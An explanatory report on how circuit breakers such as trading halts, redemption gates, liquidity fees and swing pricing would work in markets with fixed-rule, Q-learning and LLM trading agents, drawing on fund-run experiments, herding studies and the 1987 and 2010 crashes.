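# Designing financial circuit breakers for markets populated by AI agents

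## Runs, crashes and the tools built to stop them

A financial circuit breaker is a pre-set rule that halts, limits or reprices trades or withdrawals when a market or fund comes under stress. Stock exchanges stop trading after a steep fall, and fund managers cap withdrawals or charge the investors who leave. Regulators and exchanges designed these rules around people, who hesitate, panic, overlook small costs and usually calm down. Software now places many orders, and since 2026 ordinary customers of a large US broker have been able to let a language model manage an account. Whether each rule still works on these automated traders depends on how it affects a trader who wants to sell.

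### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose a mutual fund has 100 investors who own one share each. It holds $100 in cash and $900 in bonds, so its net asset value (NAV), the value of its assets per share, is $10. Investors normally buy and redeem at that price. If 30 of them redeem, the fund owes them $300. It uses up its cash and raises the other $200 by selling $250 worth of bonds in a hurry at 80 cents on the dollar. The 70 investors who stayed are left with $650, or $9.29 a share. If 60 redeem instead, the remaining 40 are left with $6.88 each. If all 100 try to redeem at once, the first 82 in the queue get their $10 and the last 18 get nothing.

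The gain from being early in that queue is the first-mover advantage. The example also shows strategic complementarity, which means that each investor has more reason to leave as more of the others leave. A run occurs when many investors withdraw at once because each fears that the others will do so first, and it can occur even if none of them believes the bonds are bad. Banks face the same problem because they promise depositors full repayment on demand but hold loans that they cannot quickly turn into cash.

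Some mass withdrawals are sensible, though. Sophia Kazinnik, a research scientist who studies how AI agents behave in a game of fund withdrawals, says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) that withdrawing early is the right decision if conditions are truly bad. In Kazinnik's sense, a system is fragile to the extent that investors withdraw when conditions do not justify it. A good circuit breaker would stop only the unjustified withdrawals, which is hard because the two kinds can look identical as they happen.

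A fire sale is a sale under pressure, at a price below what a patient seller would get. In August 2007, several quantitative equity funds, which pick stocks by formula, held similar positions and unwound them together. Each fund's sales pushed down the prices of stocks that the others also held, and the losses gave the others a reason to sell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares this episode with today's AI investment advisers.

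In a price spiral, falling prices trigger more selling. Kohli recounts that before the crash of October 1987, institutions held $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell as the market declined. Each sale lowered the price a little further, which triggered more sales. One kind of trouble easily leads to another. The bond fund's hurried sales are already a small fire sale, and they lower the NAV of any other fund that holds the same bonds.

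### The four tools

A trading halt stops trading in one security or a whole market for a set time after a large price move. The US version for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), keeps the price within a band around its recent average and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

A redemption gate caps or suspends withdrawals from a fund. If the cap is 10% of the fund and investors ask for 30%, they have to wait for two-thirds of the money they requested.

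A liquidity fee is a charge that redeeming investors pay into the fund. It compensates those who stay for the cost of selling assets to pay those who leave.

Swing pricing adjusts the price at which investors buy and redeem fund shares, so that those who trade bear the costs their trading causes. On a day of heavy withdrawals, redeeming investors receive a price somewhat below net asset value (NAV) instead of paying a separate charge.

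### Four ways to change what a seller does

Tools for stopping runs and crashes can give people time to think, bring in information or buyers, change the payoff from selling or withdrawing, or prevent people from doing either. Only the first of these depends directly on human psychology. A single tool may work in several of these ways. A trading halt, for example, prevents people from selling, and may also give them time to calm down and buyers time to arrive.

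A fifteen-minute trading pause can help frightened investors calm down and decide to keep their shares. But a program that sells whenever the price is 5% below yesterday's close will place the same order after the pause if the price hasn't changed. A pause can still be useful in an automated market because people are involved. Staff can use the time to switch off a faulty program. Kohli's model of AI-run wealth management also assumes that people consult their agents more after large market moves, a pattern familiar from research on retail investors. An anxious client can therefore still cause an agent to sell, and a pause might calm the client.

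A pause can also help by giving information time to arrive, even if nobody calms down. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) recounts how a fake press release in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. An early enough pause gives a company in that position a chance to deny the story and gives bargain hunters a chance to raise money to buy. But new information must arrive before trading resumes, and the seller must be able to take it in. A program that reads only prices cannot read a denial, so it will respond only after other traders have bid the price back up.

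Fees and swing pricing change how much investors receive when they leave. In the bond fund, charging each of the 30 leavers $1.33 (or, equivalently, setting a dealing price of $8.67) would have kept the other 70 at exactly $10 a share and removed the reason to rush. With 60 leavers the charge would have to be $1.67, so the right amount depends on how many people leave. This requires only that sellers, human or not, respond to money. Psychology still matters in choosing the size of the charge, because a fee that most people would overlook could change the decision of a program that compares two payoffs to the cent.

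A gate or a halt prevents sellers from getting out for as long as it lasts, whatever their reasoning. Their reasoning matters a great deal before it takes effect, because anyone who expects a closure has a motive to sell first. Traders call the resulting rush the magnet effect. Fear can contribute to it, but so can calculation, and there is no obvious reason to expect software to be immune.

### Three kinds of automated trader

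A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that its programmers wrote in advance. Portfolio insurance was one example, and a current one is volatility targeting, which cuts holdings when prices become more volatile. According to research cited by Kohli, up to $2 trillion is under some form of volatility management. Anyone who has the rule can work out what the algorithm will do in a crash, but predicting how thousands of such algorithms will interact is much harder.

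A Q-learning agent starts without a rule for when to sell. It keeps a score for each action, such as "redeem" or "stay", and revises the score after seeing what the action earned. In the simplest form the revision is

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)],$$

where $Q(a)$ is the score of action $a$, $r$ is the payoff just received and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a score of 10 for staying drops to 9 after a single round that pays nothing. The agent mostly takes the action with the higher score and occasionally tries the other one. It has no notion of what a fund or a fee is. A new redemption charge means nothing to it until the charge has shown up in its payoffs, perhaps many times.

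An LLM agent is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Developers connect the model to data sources and to a broker, so that it can read a description of the situation, reason about it in words and place an order. According to Wang and Saxena, many published designs divide the job among several such agents, with some acting as analysts and researchers who supply information to a manager and a trader. Unlike the other two kinds of agent, an LLM agent can respond to a rule it has never met before because it can read the rule, but its ability to read also means it can respond to a false headline.

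Q-learning and LLM agents can behave differently in a run, which is a good reason to test each tool on each kind of agent. When Kazinnik and a co-author had both kinds play the same withdrawal game, the Q-learning agents tended to withdraw too early, while the LLM agents stayed closer to the benchmark from economic theory. Kazinnik listed testing redemption fees and gates as a goal for later research, and doubted that the two kinds of agent would react alike to a swing-pricing rule.

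Actual products blur the categories. In Kohli's model, an LLM forms a view of the market, but a fixed rule may override it, for instance by halving a client's exposure to risky assets after a 15% loss. An LLM agent with a standing instruction to sell at a certain price is effectively a fixed-rule algorithm.

### How far AI agents trade today

The clearest public figures come from Robinhood, a US broker for retail investors, which opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents, according to company figures in The Information. On 29 September Robinhood reported that over 150,000 customers had done so, and it announced agents inside its own app for people with no technical knowledge. The 150,000 are only about half a percent of its customers, who number roughly 29 million according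 to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts overstates this by writing of agents "transacting" at that rate, since the tools include dozens of market-data sources and a good part of those uses are probably lookups. On the earnings call of 27 October, the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, put the assets in agentic accounts at more than $250 million, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The platform as a whole held nearly $400 billion, so agents had access to only about one dollar in 1,600.

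In the in-app version, customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. While it stays on, a trading pause can still affect a person's decision. Customers who connect their own agent can let it trade without approving every transaction. Roberts reports that other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let users connect agents. In the demonstration Roberts saw, a customer could choose from three models made by two companies, which suggests that many accounts might end up relying on the same model.

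Far more people get investment advice from AI than use it to trade for them. Kohli cites a March 2026 Investing.com survey of 938 US investors in which 62% reported using AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to assist with portfolio decisions. Most of these investors presumably still place their own orders, but they are not independent of one another if they have all asked the same model the same question. Among them, 24% named herding as a concern.

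Banks and large funds have adopted AI widely but given it little autonomy. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reported that major US banks were giving agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management by July 2026. The main source for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey put AI adoption at 86% and found little use in autonomous trading, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that some 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within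 the next year. It adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. The survey's sample is small, with about 100 firms completing the whole questionnaire, and the firms were describing themselves. But Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported a similar pattern in late November, with nearly half of surveyed firms having generative AI in production but with limited autonomy.

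Professional traders expect the gap to last. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 20 November 2026), they said the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have a stake in the answer, but the British survey supports them at least for the coming year. Their reasons apply to institutional desks and do little to hold back a retail customer with a few thousand dollars and a phone. At Robinhood, the number of agentic accounts more than doubled in under three months.

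LLM agents are too small a part of the market to have caused a crash of their own, so most of what we know about how they behave in one comes from experiments and simulations. Fixed-rule algorithms, by contrast, have been selling into real crashes since at least 1987.

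## How learning and reasoning agents decide whether to run

The most direct evidence on AI investors in a run comes from the withdrawal game in *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in 2026. They replaced the investors in a textbook model of a mutual fund first with Q-learning agents and then with LLM agents. Both kinds faced the same payoffs, so any difference in who redeemed came from how the agents decide.

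### The redemption game

The fund has $N$ investors with one share each. Of these, $A$ are active and must choose whether to redeem or stay without seeing what the others do. The rest always stay. An investor who redeems gets $R_1$, the current value of a share. To raise that cash the fund has to sell assets worth $(1+\lambda)R_1$, so $\lambda$ measures the cost of selling in a hurry. Whatever remains earns a return of $R\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 for the health of the fund's investments. If $W$ investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

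$$\frac{N-W(1+\lambda)}{N-W}\,R_1R\,\theta .$$

The fraction is the part of each remaining share that the forced sales leave intact.

Most of the experiments used $N=50$, $A=30$, $R_1=1$, $R=2$ and $\lambda=0.25$. With these values, paying all 30 active investors uses up assets worth only 37.5 out of 50, so the fund never runs out of cash. Redeeming therefore always pays 1, whatever an investor's place in the queue, and staying pays $2\theta$ times the fraction. The only reason to run is that investors who leave early shift the cost of the sales onto those who stay.

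| Health of investments, $\theta$ | Payoff from staying if nobody else redeems | Payoff from staying if all 29 others redeem | Redeeming pays more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | always |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 14 or more others redeem |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 21 or more others redeem |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 27 or more others redeem |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | never |

Below $\theta=0.5$ staying pays less than 1 even if everyone else stays, so all 30 should redeem. The upper boundary comes from the worst case for someone who stays, in which all 29 other active investors leave:

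$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{N-(A-1)}{N-(A-1)(1+\lambda)}=\frac12\cdot\frac{21}{13.75}\approx 0.764 .$$

Above the upper boundary, staying is best whatever the others do. (The working paper puts this boundary at 0.77.) Between the two boundaries, "everyone redeems" and "everyone stays" are both equilibria, because no investor would gain by being the only one to switch. At $\theta=0.6$, every investor receives 1.20 if there is no run. In a run, the active investors receive 1 and the 20 passive ones receive 0.75. The model does not determine which outcome occurs. The range in which both are possible grows quickly as assets become harder to sell, with its upper boundary rising from 0.54 when $\lambda$ is 0.05 to 0.97 when $\lambda$ is 0.35.

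This ambiguity disappears if investors see the fund's health slightly differently. Suppose each of them sees only a private signal, equal to $\theta$ plus an individual random error of at most $\eta$. Economists call this a global game. It has a single equilibrium, in which investors redeem if their signal is below a cutoff $\theta^*$. Someone whose signal lands exactly on the cutoff can't tell how many of the others have lower signals, and should treat every number of redeemers from 0 to 29 as equally likely. The average of the payoff fraction over those 30 cases is 0.874. The cutoff is the point at which staying is then worth exactly 1:

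$$\theta^*=\frac{A}{R\sum_{W=0}^{A-1}\frac{N-W(1+\lambda)}{N-W}}=\frac{1}{2\times 0.874}\approx 0.572 .$$

So if $\theta$ is between 0.5 and about 0.57, investors run on a fund that would have paid all of them more if they had stayed. Anand and colleagues measure fragility, meaning these unjustified withdrawals, as the average share of investors who redeem when $\theta$ is above 0.5.

Another version of the game adds default risk. The fund earns $R$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise nothing, so the expected return is still $R\theta$. An investor who cares only about expected returns should behave as before.

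### Learning by trial and error

Each Q-learning agent keeps a table of scores with 75 rows, one for each band of $\theta$, and two columns, one for redeeming and one for staying. It is not given the payoff formula. After each episode it updates only the score for the action it took in that band, using the rule given earlier with $\alpha=0.1$. In episode $t$ the agent acts at random with probability $0.99999^t$, and otherwise takes the action with the higher score. This probability starts near 1 and falls below 1% by the last of the agent's 500,000 episodes. Anand and colleagues repeated the training 25 times.

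Without default risk, all 30 trained agents redeemed when $\theta$ was below 0.558 and stayed when it was above, in run after run. An investor would calculate the same cutoff by assuming that each of the others decides by coin flip. That assumption fits early training, when the other agents do act at random. The cutoff is slightly lower than the global game's, even though both imply 14.5 other redeemers on average, because the global game gives more weight to cases in which nearly everyone leaves, and those hurt the remaining investors disproportionately.

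With default risk, the agents no longer behaved this well and kept redeeming up to a $\theta$ of roughly 0.85, well past the point where staying is best regardless of what others do. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, in which a learner keeps avoiding an action after a few bad outcomes. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided even cold ones.

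An agent that has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6 when $\theta$ is 0.8 and the others stay can still switch to redeeming after a run of defaults. Each default pays nothing and so lowers the agent's score for staying by a tenth of its current value. Five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the score of 1 for redeeming. Any given five rounds have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all ending in default, but an agent that plays long enough will eventually see it happen. After that it redeems, collects 1 every time and learns nothing more about staying except from increasingly rare experiments. Each agent that gives up on staying also reduces the payoff for the others. The paper predicts that, with long enough training, full redemption will prevail at every value of $\theta$ except 1, where default never happens.

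In a June 2025 draft of the paper, also titled *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single Q-learning agent with no other investors present, and default risk still made it redeem too often. To an outside observer, its withdrawals would look like the start of a panic, but a rule that removed the advantage of leaving first would not reduce them.

The final working paper adds several tests of the Q-learning agents under default risk. In one, Anand and colleagues made defaults less severe but kept the average return the same. When investors recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, the point at which the agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, to below the upper boundary of 0.764. A default with partial recovery lowers the score less, so in the example above it would take twelve defaults in a row instead of five to make redeeming look better.

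The paper also varies the learning rate $\alpha$ in a fund with $\theta=0.8$. At every rate, the agents first learned to stay. The faster learners then gradually returned to redeeming, because each default changed their scores more, while the slowest were still staying when training ended. The paper suggests that slow learning only postpones the collapse.

Redeeming had been perfectly safe, which might explain why the agents did it. To address this, a further experiment made every investor active and let the fund run out of cash, so that it could pay only the first 80% of investors if everyone tried to leave. Redeeming was now risky too, but the agents redeemed even more, up to a $\theta$ of about 0.95. When the cash runs out, investors who stayed are certain to get nothing, while those who redeemed still have a good chance of being early enough to be paid.

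How much of this would carry over to real trading software is debatable, because the collapse depends on a fixed learning rate and on experimentation that fades over time. An agent that kept trying both actions, and gave less weight to each new result as its experience grew, would eventually learn roughly what staying is worth. Anand and colleagues concede that constant experimentation would help, but they consider it unrealistic because experiments cost money. That objection is fair for agents learning in a live market but weaker for agents trained in a simulator, where defaults lose no real money. Kazinnik, speaking to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, also treated the bias as something designers could fix by changing how the agent learns. Still, the learning-rate test shows that an agent can look well trained for a long time before it goes wrong.

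Private signals without default risk had a milder effect. When the signal errors were tiny ($\eta=0.01$), the Q-learning agents stayed close to the global-game prediction. With larger errors ($\eta=0.05$), they redeemed more than theory predicts, because those who saw a bad signal left and lowered the payoff for everyone else. But they settled into lasting partial withdrawals rather than a full run. When Anand and colleagues combined default risk with precise signals, the agents redeemed at almost every value of $\theta$, and the cost of selling assets hardly mattered. Making a fund's assets easier to sell may therefore do little to calm such agents.

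### Reasoning from a description

The LLM investors had no training in the game. Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek R1-0528, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and made an independent call to it for each of the 30 investors. In each call, they gave the model the payoff formula with its numbers, told it to maximize the investor's return, and asked for a one-word decision. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero and ran the experiment three times. They then used a second language model to identify, from each investor's reasoning, what it had assumed about the other investors.

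All the investors redeemed below $\theta=0.5$ and stayed above the upper boundary, as theory predicts. Between the two, they split. At $\theta=0.55$, those who assumed that the others would see the benefit of staying together stayed, and the rest redeemed. Some of those who redeemed assumed that the others would play safe, some gave each of the others an even chance of leaving, and some considered only the worst case. Redeeming is consistent with each of these assumptions. For example, if each of the others is equally likely to leave or stay, staying is worth about 0.985 at that point, so an investor who accepts those odds should redeem, which pays 1. As $\theta$ rose, more of the investors assumed that the others would stay.

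All 30 had received the same prompt, but separate calls to a model produce tiny numerical differences even at temperature zero, and here these were enough to make the reasoning diverge. Anand and colleagues take the variety as evidence that the model wasn't simply retrieving a known answer. Retrieval could also produce variety, though, because the literature has several standard ways to analyze such games and the prompt didn't favor any of them.

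Default risk made almost no difference. The number of other redeemers at which the investors' reasoning implied that staying and redeeming would pay the same matched the formula almost exactly at all 12 values of $\theta$ checked. The investors simply multiplied the payoff by its probability, which is correct for someone whose only goal is to maximize returns. A client close to retirement might want an agent to give extra weight to a 20% chance of losing everything, and the experiment doesn't show what an agent with that instruction would do.

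Private signals led the LLM investors to reason alike. With $\theta=0.55$ and $\eta=0.05$, all 30 assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff signal. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, because some had drawn better signals than others. The theoretical average is 21 or 22 redeemers, and chance could only barely explain the gap. Across all values of $\theta$, the share who redeemed was close to the theoretical share, and fragility rose with $\lambda$ roughly as predicted.

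A little noise may have steadied the LLM investors only because the prompt described the signals in the terms of a textbook global game. Some of the investors explicitly identified it as one in their reasoning. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement if the prompt leaves out how the signals arise, but they did not test this. An agent reading the news about a real fund never gets such a description.

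Wording had a larger effect than the risk of losing everything. Fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming when the task didn't mention funds and instead described two abstract actions with the same payoffs. The authors conjecture that training on human feedback makes models cautious about money and that abstract labels don't trigger that caution. A version that described the situation in ordinary language and left the model to work out the payoffs gave about the same results as the original.

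The results also depended on which of two OpenAI models the 2025 draft used, 4o-mini or o3-mini. With $\lambda=0.05$, Anand and colleagues found that every o3-mini investor redeemed below a $\theta$ of about 0.51 and almost none did above it, a switch as sharp as the Q-learning agents showed without default risk. With $\lambda=0.35$, mass redemption lasted until $\theta$ reached about 0.60, then declined unevenly and came close to zero only above 0.85. As $\theta$ rose, the 4o-mini investors went from full redemption to none almost at once if they had no memory, and gradually if the prompt began with a short recap of the previous round.

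These differences complicate the study's main conclusion. Its summary for general readers, the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), calls the AI's architecture itself a source of financial instability. The contrast between trial-and-error learning and reasoning is real, and the hot stove effect has a clear mechanism. But the finding that LLM investors split in the middle range may be specific to DeepSeek R1 and that prompt. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the game on a 2026 model. Newer models might recognize the textbook problem more readily and converge on one answer, either staying or running.

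A one-shot game is good for isolating causes. It shows, for example, that default risk alone is enough to push Q-learning agents into redeeming, but it can't show how a run builds up, because no investor sees anyone else leave. It also doesn't include a population that mixes learners, LLM agents and people, which Kazinnik named as a subject for later work. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that work whatever kind of AI investors use, but the game contains no circuit breaker, so it doesn't test that recommendation.

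### Depositors who can see others leaving

Anand and colleagues also contrast LLM investors with human ones, who in their view share conventions that help them coordinate. No people played their game, so this claim about human investors is an assumption. Studies of bank depositors come closer to a human benchmark. Kazinnik simulated deposit withdrawals with generative AI in a 2023 working paper, *Bank Run, Interrupted*. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) first checked its simulated depositors against a laboratory experiment with people.

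In that experiment, people chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early or wait. Rajan and Ruaño gave the same choice to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Like the human subjects, it mostly waited when the fragile bank was not very vulnerable. It moved toward the safer bank as vulnerability rose and withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high. But its choices varied less than people's, with fewer eccentric or poor decisions, and adding worked examples to the prompt made them match people's choices less closely. The check covers only first-round choices in a single experiment, so it is better evidence for the direction of the model's responses than for their size.

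They then simulated three banks with 50 depositors each, modeled on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and an ordinary regional bank in March 2023. In each round, a depositor sees the bank's figures, the share of customers who withdrew in the last round, whether its own deposit is insured, and posts by its neighbors in a social network. It then withdraws or stays, and may write a post. Withdrawals change the bank's figures through a built-in rule. If 20% of depositors leave, the bank's stated probability of default rises by about two percentage points.

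In the main LLM run, SVB failed after 30% of deposits had left, First Republic failed at 40%, and the regional bank lost 6% and survived. Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3%, and insured ones at 34.5% even though they had nothing to lose by waiting. Both rates seem too high for the bank totals, presumably because they count withdrawal requests, and the simulated banks drop requests beyond 10% of deposits per round.

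The spillover rate measures how strongly bad news about SVB spreads to First Republic's customers. First Republic usually survived when this rate was below about 0.10 and usually failed when it was higher. No channel caused many failures on its own. First Republic failed in 5% of simulations with news spillover alone and in 20% with shared customers alone. It failed in 65% when shared customers were combined with a social network, and in 85% with all three channels.

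This is weaker evidence about LLMs than it appears, because the detailed LLM results come from one run with one random seed and SVB's decline was partly scripted. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula combining the bank's figures, social signals and recent withdrawals, they got the same order of failures and the same tipping point, so the cascade comes mostly from the network and the bank's balance sheet. Their comparison with global-game theory is unreliable. They calculate that depositors should withdraw if their signal is below 0.251 and put SVB at 0.93, which implies almost no withdrawals, but they report a predicted withdrawal rate of more than 99%. The results are still a useful warning about the one-shot game, because small changes in how news travels can decide whether a bank fails once agents read each other's posts.

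### Do LLM traders follow the crowd?

An agent that sees others selling may ignore its own information and sell too, which economists call herding. This is one of the few areas where LLMs have been compared directly with finance professionals. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 people working for financial institutions in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the price, all previous trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then decides what to do. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro as the traders.

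In the simpler version of the experiment, following one's own signal is always best. The professionals did so in 46% of their decisions and the models in 61%. In another version, traders know that something has happened to the asset's value, but the market maker, who sets the price, does not. The models followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. When the models did trade against their own signals, they always traded against the crowd. The models varied widely in the simpler version. Hansen and Lee (2026) report that Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 did so only 37% of the time and Nova Pro 38%, both below the professionals' 46%. These two models often declined to trade on one of the signals.

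This is less comforting because ignoring the crowd was often a mistake in the version with the uninformed market maker. The price there adjusts too slowly, so after a string of purchases the asset can still be cheap even to a trader with a bad signal. In one such case, the price was 62, and Claude 3.7 used the signal alone to value the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so the profitable decision was to buy either way. The models had such an opportunity in 37% of decisions and never took it, while the professionals took about a tenth of theirs.

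So the models herded less partly because they overlooked information, which a prompt can easily correct. When Hansen and Lee used a prompt to tell the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to write such a prompt or train a model to the same effect. An off-the-shelf model's tendency to herd less is therefore weak protection in a market where firms compete on returns. Herding of this kind may be sensible for each trader, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that it adds to extreme losses just as irrational herding does.

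Each trader in this experiment also gets its own independent signal, so acting on private information makes decisions more varied. If thousands of retail agents gave the same headline to the same model, they could all sell even if each ignored the crowd completely. Hansen and Lee deliberately excluded monoculture, the reliance of many agents on the same model or data, from their study.

The models' reasoning was less mechanical than the experiment's main results suggest. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the colors were reversed, they did so only 51% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news or sold on good.

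In other experiments, LLM traders look more human. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that they behave much like human investors and that their individual habits together produce familiar market-wide patterns. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a November survey of research on LLM trading agents, cites another study which found that models copy analyst ratings if these appear in the prompt. That setup may be closer to how a retail agent works than a laboratory experiment with colored signals, since a retail agent constantly reads other people's opinions. The survey found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

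## What flash crashes showed about stopping automated selling

The best evidence on what happens when an exchange halts all trading comes from real crashes in which fixed-rule programs did much of the selling. Experiments with simulated investors can show who wants to sell, but not what a halt does.

### October 1987: selling by formula

Portfolio insurance was meant to keep an institution's losses within a limit. In a simple version, a fund's shareholding is a multiple of the gap between the fund's total value and a chosen floor. With a fund worth $100, a floor of $80 and a multiple of three, the fund holds $60 in shares. If share prices fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 and the gap shrinks to $14, so it should hold only $42 in shares. It still has $54, so it must sell $12 worth, more than a fifth of its shares, into a market that is already falling.

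On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% of its value, and programs that sold by formula were among the sellers. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) responded with the first circuit breakers, according to *Circuit Breakers*, a survey of international trading venues. A halt could not have changed what the formula required, so it could only have helped by giving buyers time to estimate how much formula selling was still to come.

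### 6 May 2010: five seconds without trading

The Flash Crash of 2010 centered on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave the official account in a joint report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes at length.

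Traders were already nervous about Greek debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price.

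High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used confidential records of every E-mini trade to estimate how much these firms could absorb. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Meanwhile, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy.

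Once the high-frequency traders had as many contracts as they would hold, they started selling too, mostly to each other. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund company's algorithm used volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, so this trading inflated its estimate. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume calls for selling 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around twice, the volume doubles and the rule calls for selling 1,800, although no new buyers have arrived. The price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the remaining buy orders dwindled to less than 1% of the morning's level.

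At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed to prevent chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. The safeguard paused trading when such a chain would have moved the price more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then held an auction to set a single reopening price. Prices steadied at once and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

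The seller's algorithm kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Its rule measured volume over a minute, so a five-second gap made little difference. The slower market makers also waited until after the pause to sell what they had accumulated, so the recovery depended on buyers. Although five seconds gave people little time to reconsider, programs had plenty of time to send new orders, and the auction pooled those orders instead of letting each sale execute in a market with almost no buy orders.

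The pause did not protect individual shares. Many firms that normally quoted prices for them had their own automatic stops, and the plunge triggered them at around 2:45. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They worried about faulty data, their own losses and the possibility that exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of firms withdrew completely, and some shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover.

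Customers' sell orders kept arriving and were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the going price when they don't want to trade. Some shares sold for a penny or less. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges canceled those trades that evening. The existing market-wide halts never took effect. In its own review, which argues that its markets functioned properly, CME Group reported that it had canceled no trades.

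### What caused the crash, and what ended it

The fund company's responsibility is still in dispute. Waddell & Reed, which press reports widely identified as the seller, said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the regulators' preliminary report also allowed that the turmoil might have caused the fall in the futures, rather than the reverse. Kirilenko and colleagues note that people also disagree about how the algorithm sold. The data vendor Nanex argues that the algorithm only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would have put less direct pressure on the price. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, finance researchers with access to the algorithm's trades, found that half its orders were meant to sell immediately at the best available price.

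High-frequency traders are also often blamed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and these firms' buying and selling was about the same during the fall as on the three days before, whereas the slower market makers did change their behavior. The fast programs neither rushed to sell nor did much to slow the fall. However, the records contain only completed trades, so they can't show whether the firms had withdrawn offers to buy that nobody had yet accepted. The finding also isn't independent support for the official account, which drew on an early version of the same research.

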